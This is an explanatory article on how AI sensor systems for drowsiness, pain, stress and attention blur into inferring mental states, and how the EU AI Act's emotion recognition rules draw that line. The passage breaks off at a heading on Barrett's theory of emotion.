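# Where physiological state inference ends and mental state inference begins in AI systems

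## From a sensor reading to a claim about a person

Physiological state inference is the use of sensors and software to estimate the condition of a person's body, such as whether a driver is asleep or a patient's heart is racing. Mental state inference is the attempt to estimate what a person feels, believes or intends. AI systems do both, often with the same camera or wristband. Since 2024, every new vehicle in the European Union has had to carry a drowsiness detector, according to *UL-DD* (Bodaghi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), a paper that presents recordings of drowsy drivers.

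A driver may want a car to react when their eyes close but object to it keeping a record of their moods. People disagree about whether a car can do the first without doing some of the second. Two terms help explain the disagreement. A bodily signal is anything a sensor records from a person, such as eyelid position, heart rate or vocal pitch. An attribution is a label or score that a system gives the person based on these signals, whether or not it is correct.

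### Four steps from eyelids to blame

A camera behind the steering wheel might record that a driver's eyelids are closed at night. Software calculates how much of the last minute they were closed, and the system reports drowsiness. Later, someone such as an employer or insurer might read the log and conclude that the driver was careless or chose to keep driving while tired.

The smallest claim is about what the sensor recorded, and even that can fail if the recording is poor. The US Federal Highway Administration's *PERCLOS*, a 1998 brief on a laboratory test of drowsiness detectors, reports that glare from other equipment spoiled the eyelid video of 4 men out of 14. When the video is good, anyone can settle a disagreement about the eyelids by watching it.

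Computing how long the eyes stay closed requires a rule for what counts as closed. PERCLOS, short for percentage of eyelid closure, is the share of a minute during which the eyes are at least 80 percent closed, so it captures slow droops and mostly excludes blinks. Researchers chose the one-minute window and the 80 percent threshold, and they also tried 70 percent. In 1998, trained scorers judged eyelid closure by eye. Whether a person or software does the scoring, the result describes the eyelids, and the camera images and some arithmetic support it.

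"Drowsiness", by contrast, names a condition of the person. Drooping lids are one sign of it, but people also close their eyes because the sun is low or the air is dry, so a claim that someone is drowsy needs support from outside the video. In the 1998 test, researchers kept the 14 men awake for 42 hours. Every two hours, the men spent twenty minutes pressing a button whenever a light came on, and a response slower than half a second counted as a lapse. For the ten men with usable video, the correlation between PERCLOS and lapses across sessions ranged from 0.67 to 0.97. On average, PERCLOS tracked lapses better than any other device in the test and better than the men's own ratings of their sleepiness. This is good evidence for men kept awake in a laboratory, over twenty-minute periods, but the minute-by-minute correlations were lower.

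Blaming a driver for drowsiness requires different evidence from detecting it, because carelessness and choice depend on what the driver knew and intended. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Assessment of Drowsiness Using the Johns Drowsiness Scale (JDS)* (2026) analysed drives by normally rested people on a deliberately boring road, with cruise control on and the radio off. Of these drivers, 82 percent rated themselves sleepy or very sleepy at some point, and the early signs came on average within half an hour. So a person who slept well and set out responsibly can show much the same eyelid signs as someone who had been up all night. It is also unclear when the drowsiness started, because the average onset ranged from 13 to 57 minutes into the trip, depending on the measure and the threshold. An accusation that someone drove drowsy for half an hour could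 therefore depend on the choice of measure. Even a firm starting time would not establish whether the driver had noticed the drowsiness or had anywhere to stop.

### Where the word "drowsy" comes from

PERCLOS is a fixed formula, but many newer detectors are trained classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort cases into categories. The *UL-DD* recordings show what goes into one. Nineteen people drove a truck simulator, most of them for two 40-minute sessions, one alert and one sleepy. Three cameras and two wristbands recorded signals including heart rate, skin temperature and sweat-gland activity. Raw video is bulky and full of irrelevant detail, so software reduced each face to 68 landmark points and then to movements such as a drooping lid or a dropping jaw. Measurements like these are called features. For labels, the drivers rated themselves every four minutes on the Karolinska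 Sleepiness Scale, a nine-point scale that ends at "very sleepy". Training adjusts the classifier's internal settings until its output for a given set of features matches the label as often as possible. The classifier can then run on people who have given no ratings.

Such a detector estimates the number the driver would have given. Trained on the same faces with different labels, it would estimate something else, and labels vary a good deal. Bodaghi and colleagues describe one older data set in which people pretended to be drowsy, and another in which viewers watched ten-second clips and voted on them. At the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, raters score a minute of video on a 100-point scale, based on the driver's facial tone, behaviour and mannerisms. A classifier trained on the viewers' votes predicts how viewers would vote, and it may also detect drowsiness, but only as well as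 those viewers could.

*Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (Wang, Ayas and colleagues, 2025) compared four data sets with "drowsy" or "fatigued" labels. In one, "fatigued" meant the two minutes after exercise, as opposed to the two minutes before. In another, outside raters judged drowsiness from the faces of people on a monotonous automated drive. The label was associated with faster breathing in the exercise data and slower breathing in the driving data. The lowest level of skin conductance, a measure of sweating, also moved in opposite directions. A model trained on the exercise data would therefore treat a drowsy driver's readings on these two features as evidence against fatigue.

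They also found that the odds of a "drowsy" label were about twelve times as high with outside criteria as with self-ratings. That figure is hard to interpret because both data sets with outside criteria involved exercise or monotony, while both self-rated ones involved lost sleep or mental work. The difference could therefore reflect the cause of the tiredness as well as the type of label. It is also unclear which labels count as objective. Wang and colleagues class raters' judgements of faces as objective, but the Virginia Tech institute, whose method goes back to the same 1994 work, describes its ratings as subjective assessments.

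Two detectors with different names can also be trained on nearly the same labels. *Mental State Assessment and Validation Using Personalized Physiological Biometrics* describes one model for mental fatigue and another for stress, both trained on recordings from 18 people. Both models took their "low" examples from a session of quiet breath-counting and their "high" examples from a hard memory task, in which people had to say whether each letter matched the one three places back. The fatigue model used only the second half of the memory task, and some versions of the stress model added heartbeat data, but the contrast was otherwise the same. Someone can be tired and calm, but the training data contained no condition designed to separate fatigue from stress.

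A classifier can sometimes improve on its labels. If raters make random mistakes, training tends to average them out. But if all the labels share an error, a classifier that matches them reproduces it. PERCLOS predicted lapses better than the men's own ratings did, but the researchers could find that out only because they also had the button test.

### Right compared with what?

People train or test a detector against a reference measure called ground truth. Often this is self-report, a person's own statement or rating of their state, as in *UL-DD*. *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* (2026), another report from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, instead treats drivers' self-ratings on the same sleepiness scale as a detector and checks them against several other measures. The ratings caught 64 to 74 percent of drowsy cases and raised false alarms in 22 to 32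 percent of non-drowsy cases. Drivers also rated themselves drowsier than researchers rated them at the same moment. The report describes this as the drivers overestimating, but if their ratings had been the ground truth, the same gap would mean that the researchers had underestimated.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The counts below are invented, but the rates fall within the ranges just given. They cover 1,000 minutes of driving, 100 of which are labeled drowsy in the ground truth.

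| | Drowsy | Not drowsy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 70 | 225 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 675 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is 70 out of 100, or 70 percent, and specificity is 675 out of 900, or 75 percent. A single flag is still weak grounds for blaming a driver, because only 70 of the 295 flagged minutes, fewer than one in four, were drowsy. Alert minutes were nine times as common as drowsy ones, so even at 75 percent specificity they produced 225 false flags.

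Such a table cannot establish construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the thing it is named for, because the table assumes that the ground truth is correct. A detector trained and tested on people acting drowsy could score 100 percent on both counts and still be useless on a motorway. PERCLOS has been described in several ways. The Federal Highway Administration brief calls it a measure of alertness in the title and of drowsiness in the text. The full report behind the brief, *Evaluation of Techniques for Ocular Measurement as an Index of Fatigue* (Dinges, Mallis and colleagues, 1998), calls it an index of "lapses in visual attention". These terms differ in meaning, since a driver lost in thought may miss a light while wide awake. The button test counted missed and late responses to a light, so "lapses in visual attention" is closest to what the researchers measured.

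### What makes a state mental

According to Pernu's *The Five Marks of the Mental* (2017), philosophers usually recognise two marks of a mental state. The first is that the state is felt, meaning there is something it is like to be in it. The second is that the state is about something, a property philosophers call intentionality (the term covers far more than intending to act). A belief that it will rain is about rain, even if no rain comes. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano held that everything mental has this property and nothing physical does. Pernu adds free will, purpose and answerability to norms, and offers all five marks as symptoms of the mental rather than a definition. The first two are largely sufficient for sorting detectors. A state counts as mental if it is felt or is about something. A physiological state is a condition of the body that can be described without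 saying what the person feels or thinks.

Anger is an easy case because it is both felt and directed at something. The main theories of emotion reviewed in Tappolet's *Foundations of Emotion* (2025) agree on this, though they disagree about much else. Tappolet gives the example of anger at one's boss, which involves a felt readiness to act, directed at the boss, whom the angry person takes to have been offensive. A heart-rate trace may show this readiness, but it does not identify the boss as the target.

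Detecting sleep is a clear case of physiological inference. *Functions and Mechanisms of Sleep* gives the classic criteria for mammals, which include little movement, weak response to stimuli, closed eyes, slower breathing and characteristic brain waves. How sleeping feels is not one of the criteria, and a recording can show that a sleeper's own report is wrong. *Sleep State Misperception in Insomnia* describes people who report sleeping very little or not at all on nights when the recordings show normal or nearly normal sleep. Dreams are mental, but a technician can score the night without knowing their content. Insomnia is different because doctors diagnose it from the patient's complaint alone.

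People ordinarily think of pain both as a condition of the body and as an experience. They say the pain is in the hand, as they would of a bruise. But if an anaesthetic completely numbs an injured thigh, the pain stops while the injury remains, and some chronic pain persists in a limb with nothing wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* concludes that the dominant everyday idea is of pain as an experience. It quotes the definition that the International Association for the Study of Pain first drew up in 1979. According to the note accompanying that definition, nerve activity set off by an injury is not itself pain. It is less obvious whether the experience of pain is also about anything, and many philosophers have used pains and undirected anxiety as counterexamples to Brentano's claim that all mental states are about something. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as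 the mark of the mental*, replies that bodily sensation is a way of perceiving one's own body, so concentrating on an ache requires concentrating on the part that aches.

Fatigue is a hard case because the word covers two things. *Toward the unity of pathological and exertional fatigue* separates perceived fatigue, a feeling of weariness, from performance fatigability, a measurable decline in what someone can do, and either can occur without the other. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* reports that the field still has no standard taxonomy. When a system outputs "fatigue," it is therefore unclear whether the label refers to a feeling or a decline in performance.

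Stress is defined in terms of both body and mind. The HRL researchers, who admit that a precise definition is elusive, cite an account of stress as the body's response to threats against resources that the person values. A researcher can measure cortisol in saliva without knowing what the person values, but needs to know this to tell whether the cortisol reflects a threat to those resources.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* links attention to the "selective directedness of our mental lives", but part of attention is visible from the outside. In 1890, William James divided attending into adjusting the sense organs and preparing inwardly by imagining the thing one is looking or listening for. In one of his examples, a listener plays a G on the piano, keeps imagining it, and then strikes a low C and can hear the G within it. A camera can record eyes turning to the road,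 but it can't record the listener imagining the G.

*Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions* (Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues, 2020), a US Army Research Laboratory report, lists stress and fatigue alongside trust as unobservable mental states that a model should infer from observable signals. Views differ on where the boundary between physical and mental inference lies. One view is that it depends on the kind of state, so detecting tiredness or pain is physical inference and detecting emotion or intention is mental inference. Another is that fatigue, pain, stress and attention are already mental, so a system makes a claim about the mind as soon as it names one of them. A third is that it depends on the claim and how it is used. On this view, an eyelid reading that sets off an alarm is about the body, but the same reading is about the mind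 if someone uses it to show that the driver did not care.

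## The view that physical states form a separate category

European Union law draws the line by the kind of state a system infers. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, restricts systems that infer emotions or intentions from a person's face, voice or movements, but not systems that infer pain or fatigue. A drowsiness camera in a lorry and an anger detector in a call centre therefore fall into different legal categories, even if the two work in much the same way.

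The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. Biometric data is personal data, such as a picture of someone's face, that comes from technical processing of their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

Pain and fatigue are mentioned in a recital, not in the article itself. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but are not rules themselves. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives eleven examples of "emotions or intentions", including happiness, anger, contempt and amusement, all of them emotions. It excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue", and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers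 to prevent accidents. It also excludes the detection of obvious expressions and gestures, such as a frown or a raised voice, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets these rules. In one example, a television broadcaster uses a device to count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. This is not emotion recognition, but concluding that a person is happy is. The rules therefore don't cover claims about the face alone, and the kind of state matters only when a system makes a claim about the person.

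More examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). No final version had appeared by early December. Neither set of guidelines is binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

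### What depends on the classification

Since February 2025, the EU has banned selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets both settings broadly. A workplace can be a car or a video call, and the ban protects job applicants as well as employees. A language-learning app may respond to its users' emotions if they chose to use it, but not if their school requires it. Call-centre software may track the customer's anger but not the employee's.

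The exception is narrow. Medical use means therapeutic use of certified medical devices, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer has to show that the system is strictly necessary and consider less intrusive alternatives. The employer may not use data collected under the exception for any other purpose.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk. People who build and use high-risk systems must make sure the systems are accurate, assess and reduce the risks, and provide for human oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that a 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

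Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an organisation that uses emotion recognition must tell everyone exposed to it, no later than their first exposure. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and it holds even if the software analyses recordings afterwards. A game company could meet it with a pop-up before the game starts, telling players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. The rule does not require the organisation to explain why it uses emotion recognition, and it exempts some police uses.

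The Commission issued its transparency guidelines on 20 July, three days before the consultation on its draft high-risk guidelines closed. The transparency guidelines refer readers to that draft for the meaning of emotion recognition, so a duty already in force relies on worked examples that the Commission may still change.

| | Infers emotions at work or in education | Infers emotions elsewhere | Infers only pain or fatigue |
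|---|---|---|---|
| Is it legal? | No, except for medical or safety reasons | Generally yes | Yes, as far as these rules go |
| High-risk duties from December 2027 | Yes, if an exception applies | Yes | Not as emotion recognition |
| Duty to inform people | Yes, if an exception applies | Yes | No |

Data protection law still covers a fatigue detector's recordings, and the system can be high-risk simply because it is used to manage workers. But the limit on reusing data applies only to systems that rely on the exception, and a fatigue detector does not need it. An employer who monitors stress among people handling dangerous chemicals may not use the readings to judge their performance, but the emotion recognition rules place no such limit on a haulage firm whose cameras detect only fatigue. A driver who loses a job over a fatigue log may not see why it had less protection than a record of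 their moods would have had.

### Why a lawmaker might put the line here

The most practical reason for treating physical states separately is to prevent accidents. A lorry cab is a workplace, so if fatigue counted as an emotion, a drowsiness camera would be illegal there unless it met the safety exception. Lawmakers would then have been demanding special justification for drowsiness detectors that another law requires in new vehicles.

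Most drowsiness cameras would probably qualify for the safety exception, but it lifts only the ban. The cameras would still be high-risk systems, including those in private cars, and every manufacturer would have to meet the corresponding duties. Excluding fatigue from the definition avoids both the ban and the high-risk classification.

Another reason is legal certainty, since a company has to know which rules apply before it sells a product. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a company that sells a fatigue detector can classify it by what the company says it detects. Some critics would instead draw the line according to how people use the result, but a manufacturer may not know at the time of sale what each customer will do with it.

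Recital 44 of the Act, which the European Commission quotes in its 2025 guidelines, also describes "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies. Sleep and slow reactions are easier to check, with brain recordings and button-press tests. This is a good reason to treat fatigue differently from contempt, but a weaker reason to group pain with fatigue, since pain does not reliably correspond to injury.

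A better defence of classing pain as a physical state starts from what people want to keep private. The guidelines list privacy, dignity and freedom of thought among the rights at stake, and stress that workers and students are in a weak position to object. A manager who learns that a driver is exhausted has learned something personal, but not the driver's opinion of the manager, which detecting contempt would reveal.

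Most of the emotions in Recital 18 are typically about something, as when people feel ashamed of a mistake or amused by a joke. Pain and tiredness are felt too, but if they are about anything, it is probably the person's own body. "Physical" could therefore be a loose term for states that do not reveal a person's view of the world around them. The Commission does not make this argument, but it is probably the strongest case for separating physical states from emotions, because it explains why a state can be felt and still call for less protection than anger.

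### The words that Parliament wanted

The European Parliament's 2023 version of the definition covered "thoughts" and "states of mind" as well as emotions and intentions. The final text keeps only "emotions or intentions".

Without the broader words, the Act does not clearly classify some states. Suppose a camera system judged from students' faces whether they had understood a proof, or from a witness's eyes whether the witness recognised a photograph. Understanding and recognition are mental on any ordinary view, but they are not obviously emotions or intentions, nor are they physical states like fatigue. The Act therefore restricts one group of mental states, excludes a group of physical ones, and leaves others unassigned, rather than dividing the body from the mind.

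The Commission has narrowed the gap by reading "emotions" broadly. Its 2025 guidelines say that companies cannot escape the rules by calling anger an "attitude", and its 2026 draft lists curiosity and boredom as emotions. The draft also treats police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" to assess whether someone is likely to fight as inferring the person's "emotional or mental state", in this case anger. That phrase is closer to the wording Parliament proposed than to the wording of the Act. A company fighting a penalty could argue that lawmakers considered the words "states of mind" and left them out. A court might still side with the Commission, especially on boredom, which is easier to describe as an emotion than understanding a proof is.

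### Attention in a classroom and in a car

Attention is a good test of where the line falls because it has a visible part and an inner part. Under the 2025 guidelines, a school may not use emotion recognition to infer students' "interest and attention". It may track where students look during an online exam, for example to detect whether they are consulting forbidden material, because this does not involve inferring emotions. If the school also uses the software to detect anxiety or emotional arousal, the ban applies.

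The exam rule is easy to defend because gaze direction is a fact about the eyes, and a supervisor can check whether there was a phone where the student was looking. The supervisor may then suspect cheating, but the software has not reported an intention. The classroom rule is harder to explain, because attention is not on the recital's list and the guidelines give no reason for including it. The example describes "an emotion recognition AI system" that infers attention, which may mean that the system first detects emotions such as boredom and works out attention from those. If so, software that estimated attention purely from head position might be legal. The broader reading is that attention to a lesson is itself close enough to an emotion for the rule to apply. Schools and their suppliers cannot tell from the example which reading is right.

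The draft reaches the opposite result for cars. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page, which lists the draft's examples, places a system that detects when a driver "loses focus" outside the emotion recognition rules. The page explains the phrase as drowsiness, falling asleep or a sudden health problem, and says that the system is not high-risk because pain and fatigue are physical states. That reasoning works for the conditions listed, but it does not cover a lapse of attention in a rested, healthy driver who is looking at the road and thinking about an argument at home. The example does not settle whether a car that detected such a lapse would be inferring an emotion, a physical state or neither.

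In the draft's example from the games industry, a game tracks players' "body posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gazes". The driver system tracks the same four things. The rules cover the game because it infers excitement, anger, frustration and amusement, and exclude the driver system because it infers drowsiness and illness. The inferred states must therefore separate the two systems, since the sensors cannot, and this is how a line based on the kind of state should work.

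### Stress at work

In *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Wolters Kluwer, April 2025), Marassi writes that defining the scope of the ban and its exceptions is "not entirely straightforward". Stress is one example. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, employers cannot use health or safety grounds to justify general monitoring of stress levels at work. But they would need those grounds only if the monitoring would otherwise break the ban, which applies only to inferring emotions or intentions. The Commission therefore seems to treat stress as an emotion, though it never says so.

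Another passage in the guidelines supports the opposite reading. It forbids employers from using devices for "measuring anxiety based on measured stress levels", which treats stress as the measurement and anxiety as the emotion inferred from it. A wristband that reported only stress would not have inferred anxiety.

The difference matters to anyone selling wristbands to offices. If stress is an emotion, the product is illegal there unless an exception applies. If stress is a bodily response, the product is illegal only when it is used to infer how people feel, and a seller might try to avoid the ban by labelling the output "physiological strain". The rule on general stress monitoring suggests that the Commission would reject that label, but it gives no test for deciding when strain becomes stress. Scientific definitions of stress do not provide one either, because they refer to both body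 and mind.

Illness causes a similar problem. Under the guidelines, identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition, yet a system to detect burnout or depression at work "would remain prohibited", even though depression is an illness. The two statements are compatible if "sick" means physically ill, or if the Commission assumes that a system could detect depression only by first detecting sadness. The Commission does not say which. A system that screened for depression from sleep and movement alone would be prohibited on the first reading but not on the second.

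### Whether purpose and danger explain the results

A defender of the Act could reply that these examples are consistent given what each system is for, since the definition refers to a system's purpose. A school that measures attention wants to know how its students are responding to a lesson, while an exam supervisor wants to know whether they are looking at notes. The car's system is meant to prevent a crash. Danger also explains the treatment of stress, because the guidelines allow employers to measure raised stress or poor concentration when it poses a specific danger, such as around dangerous machinery.

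This reply accounts for most of the results, but it does not show that danger decides what counts as an emotion. The draft treats cameras that scan a concert crowd for aggression as emotion recognition, even though they are used for safety, to direct guards where they are needed. It treats a smartwatch that uses the wearer's voice and heart rate to monitor moods such as sadness or boredom the same way. The watch is meant to help its owner, and under the draft it does not matter whether anyone else sees the results. A helpful or protective purpose does not take a system outside the definition. In a workplace or school, it can at most help to justify an exception.

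So if danger were the reason the driver system is outside the definition, the concert cameras should be outside it too. The draft's explanation, that drowsiness is a physical state, is better. A defender of this view can then keep physical and mental states separate by reading the car example narrowly, to cover sleepiness and illness but not a wandering mind. This leaves open how to classify attention when a system infers it directly. The classroom example suggests that a car system that does this would fall within the definition, which car manufacturers would not want.

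Relying on purpose has another weakness, because the provider describes the purpose and could choose a convenient description. The Commission's warning about "attitudes" is one safeguard against this. A footnote in the 2025 guidelines goes further by referring to technology that is "capable of inferring emotions" when a company puts it on the market. Read literally, the footnote could cover a camera sold only to detect fatigue, if its software could also detect anger. That reading would remove much of the certainty the exclusion was supposed to provide, and it is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which depends on purpose and does not mention capability.

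### Why typing counts and text does not

The Act also distinguishes between kinds of data. Under the 2025 guidelines, the ban covers inferring emotions from the way someone types but not from the content of the text, because the text is not biometric data. If an employee writes "I'm fine", the rhythm of the keystrokes is a behavioural characteristic, like a person's walk, but the meaning of the words is not a physical or behavioural characteristic of the employee. By the same reasoning, the sound of a voice counts as biometric data. In the draft's call-centre example, software judges a customer's satisfaction from tone, pitch and volume.

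It makes no difference whether the software could identify the caller. EU data protection law limits the term "biometric data" to data that can confirm who someone is, and the 2025 guidelines point out that the AI Act drops this condition. The European Commission's *Recital 14* makes this less clear, because it says the Act's term should be interpreted in the light of the data protection one. But it also mentions recognising emotions as a separate use of such data, which supports the broader reading.

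One reasonable argument for treating words differently is that people choose what to write and usually know that someone will read it, while their voice or the way they type may reveal things they did not mean to share. But people also write under pressure, and text can reveal a state of mind more directly than a face can. For example, an employee may write that they intend to resign. Under the guidelines, an employer may not use the voices and images in video calls to monitor the emotional tone of a team. This ban would not apply if the employer ran similar software on the team's written messages, although data protection and employment law might.

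This part of the line depends on the data used to infer a state, not on whether the state is physical or mental. Anger is the same kind of state whether it is inferred from a chat message or a voice. The consequences are clearest for AI companions, chatbots that people use for company or emotional support. The European Commission says in its draft that language-based companions are not specifically classed as high-risk, but may be if they infer emotions from voice or video calls. A company could therefore have to tell users about emotion recognition when they speak to a companion but not when they type to it, even if the software reaches the same estimate of their mood.

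## The view that fatigue, pain, stress and attention are already mental states

The AI Act classes fatigue as a physical state, but engineers who build fatigue detectors often call it a mental one. *Mental State Assessment and Validation Using Personalized Physiological Biometrics* applies the term "mental state" to fatigue, stress and attention, and uses the phrase "physiological mental states". Neubauer and colleagues write that fatigue and stress represent "abstract mental, emotional, and cognitive features".

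The word "state" is weak evidence that fatigue, pain, stress and attention are mental. Neubauer and colleagues take the term from control engineering, where it means the quantities needed to predict what a system will do next. Their example is a robot whose position and speed an engineer estimates from motion sensors. A robot's position is inferred but not mental, so the need to infer fatigue does not make fatigue mental. A stronger argument comes from how doctors and psychologists define the four states. If pain is an experience by definition, a system's report that someone is in pain is a claim about that person's mind, regardless of how the law classifies it.

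### Pain and the nerve signals that warn of injury

The International Association for the Study of Pain currently defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles an experience that does. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes the two years of argument behind the revision and lists the World Health Organization among the bodies that adopted the original definition.

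The definition includes the word "emotional" because pain is always unpleasant. A note to the original 1979 definition says that a pricking sensation is not pain unless the person finds it unpleasant, and calls pain "always a psychological state". The 2020 notes drop that phrase and describe pain as a personal experience influenced by biological, psychological and social factors. The newer wording is softer, but pain still counts as mental because an experience is something a person feels.

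Pain is distinct from nociception, the nervous system's response to a harmful stimulus. When someone touches a hot pan, for example, nerve endings in the skin fire and signals travel to the spinal cord and brain. Nociception often occurs without the person feeling anything. *Pain Perception and Modulation* gives the example of people who shift their posture automatically, before an injury develops, and *The Consciousness of Pain* reports that researchers have detected nociceptive signals in patients unconscious under anaesthesia. Pain can also occur without nociception. Some amputees feel pain in the limb they have lost, and *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* lists conditions, including fibromyalgia and some chronic back pain, in which people hurt although doctors can find no damage to the body.

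Raja and colleagues report that their task force wrote in a 2019 draft that pain "cannot be reduced to activity in sensory pathways", which is a claim about what pain is. In the final note, the task force instead warned that nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone, so even a detector that recorded those neurons perfectly could not show from the recording alone that someone was in pain.

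The task force also consulted the philosopher Peter Singer. He and two colleagues objected that the old definition confused what pain is with how to tell whether someone has it. They proposed defining pain as a conscious experience and listing its signs separately, including bodily and neural ones. This distinction is useful for classifying systems that use cameras to detect pain in people who cannot describe it, such as infants. The evidence is physical, such as a facial expression or a movement, but a system that reports pain is inferring an experience, just as a system that detects anger from scowls is inferring an emotion.

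Without the exclusion in Recital 18, a regulator could plausibly argue that a pain detector is an emotion recognition system, because pain is partly emotional under the standard medical definition.

### Stress as a judgement about a situation

The psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman argued that stress depends on how a person judges a situation, which they called appraisal. In their account, quoted in *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel*, people are under stress when they see a situation as a danger to their well-being and as "taxing or exceeding" their resources.

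Appraisal has two parts. In primary appraisal, the person judges what is at stake, and may see the situation as irrelevant, harmless or stressful. A stressful situation may involve harm already done, a threat of harm, or a challenge. In secondary appraisal, the person judges whether they can cope. Suppose two call-centre workers learn that a manager will listen to their next ten calls. One expects praise, while the other is on a final warning and has no savings. Only the second is likely to find this stressful, and that stress may fade if the manager explains that the purpose is training. *Dynamics of a stressful encounter* builds such changes into the theory by studying what people think and do as an encounter unfolds.

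On this account, stress is about something, and the second worker's stress is about the calls and the job. The worker may not be able to describe it, because people make both kinds of appraisal mostly unconsciously, according to *Profiling resilience*. A worker who denies being stressed may therefore be wrong, but anyone who uses a sensor reading to contradict the worker is still making a claim about how the worker sees their situation.

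In a passage quoted in *Oncology nurses' perceptions of work stress and its sources*, Lazarus argued that stress arises when someone with particular vulnerabilities meets a situation they see as a threat, so it belongs to neither the person nor the surroundings alone. On this account, wristbands sold as stress detectors miss part of what stress is, because they measure only the person.

According to the theory, the body's response also depends partly on what the person thinks. *Category-Specific Stress Mindsets* says that threat appraisals tend to increase activity in the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis, the system of glands that releases the hormone cortisol, while challenge appraisals tend to go with better outcomes. If so, two people doing the same task may have different cortisol levels because one expects to fail.

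This casts doubt on the labels used for some stress detectors. For its stress models, *Mental State Assessment and Validation Using Personalized Physiological Biometrics* labeled everyone doing the hard memory task as highly stressed. On Lazarus and Folkman's account, each person's stress would depend on whether they cared about doing well and thought they could manage the task. For someone who did not care, the "high stress" label would be wrong even if the task made their brain work hard.

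The evidence for appraisal theory has a weakness, however. *Mechanisms and Contingencies of Stress in University Students*, a review of research on what makes students more or less prone to stress, notes that researchers often accept some assumptions of the leading stress theories without testing them, and that the tests they do run rely mainly on self-report. People who say that a demand is too much for them will probably also say that they are stressed, so a match between the two answers is weak evidence that the appraisal caused any change in the body.

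### Four conditions called fatigue

Whether fatigue is mental depends on which condition the word refers to, and it can refer to at least four.

| | What it is | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep pressure | A need for sleep that builds up while someone is awake | Time how quickly they fall asleep in a dark, quiet room |
| Muscle fatigue | A loss of strength in muscles after use | Compare grip strength before and after exercise |
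| Mental fatigue | A decline in concentration and judgement after long mental effort | Count mistakes as a demanding task goes on |
| Feeling of tiredness | Weariness as the person experiences it | Ask them |

Different kinds of fatigue can occur separately. A rower's arms may give out while the rower is wide awake. Coffee can remove the feeling of tiredness for a few hours without replacing lost sleep. An accountant who has spent all day on tax returns may be unable to face another one but also unable to nap.

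Sleep pressure and muscle fatigue are conditions of the body, and anyone can describe them without mentioning what the person feels or thinks. The feeling of tiredness is mental because it is felt. Mental fatigue is harder to classify, partly because researchers use the term inconsistently. *AI-driven biomedical perspectives on mental fatigue in the post-COVID-19 Era* (Parveen, Heyat and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a state of cognitive exhaustion and calls the concept vague. The paper includes sleepiness among the signs, which blurs mental fatigue with sleep pressure, and also mentions a desire to stop the current activity. That desire is about the activity, so on this description mental fatigue is more than a drop in performance. Counting an accountant's mistakes, for example, would not show whether the accountant could no longer concentrate or no longer wanted to.

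In a different criticism of the AI Act, *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) asks whether fatigue is a purely physical state caused by lack of sleep or a symptom of depression. The cause of fatigue affects what a fatigue detector might reveal about a person, but it does not determine whether fatigue is a mental state. A blush is a change in the skin even when embarrassment causes it. Likewise, depression can keep someone awake, and the resulting sleep pressure is the same bodily condition a night shift would produce. Fatigue is mental only if it is felt or is about something.

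### Attention and where the eyes point

Attention is always directed at something. A driver absorbed in a text message is paying close attention, but to the phone. An inattention warning in a car is therefore a claim about what occupies the driver's mind. *Mental State Assessment and Validation Using Personalized Physiological Biometrics* defines attention partly as the ability to focus on "task-related items", so whether someone counts as attentive depends on their task. A passenger could be absorbed in the same message without being distracted from anything.

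People can look at something without noticing it. *The neurobiology of interoception and affect* (Feldman, Bliss-Moreau and Lindquist) describes a classic experiment in which people busy watching others pass a basketball failed to notice someone in a gorilla costume walk through the scene. An eye tracker could have shown that the gorilla was in view, but not that the viewers had missed it. People can also attend to things they are not looking at, as when someone faces a dinner companion while listening to the next table.

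The attention model in the biometrics paper took its labels from participants' own reports rather than their gaze. Participants repeatedly counted their breaths from one to ten and pressed a button when they lost count. The researchers labelled six seconds of brain recordings before each press as mind-wandering and six seconds after it as attentive. Any lapse that participants didn't notice went unrecorded. This is a reasonable way to study attention, but because the labels depended on people noticing that their thoughts had drifted, the model's output is an estimate of a mental state.

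### Barrett's theory of how the brain makes an emotion

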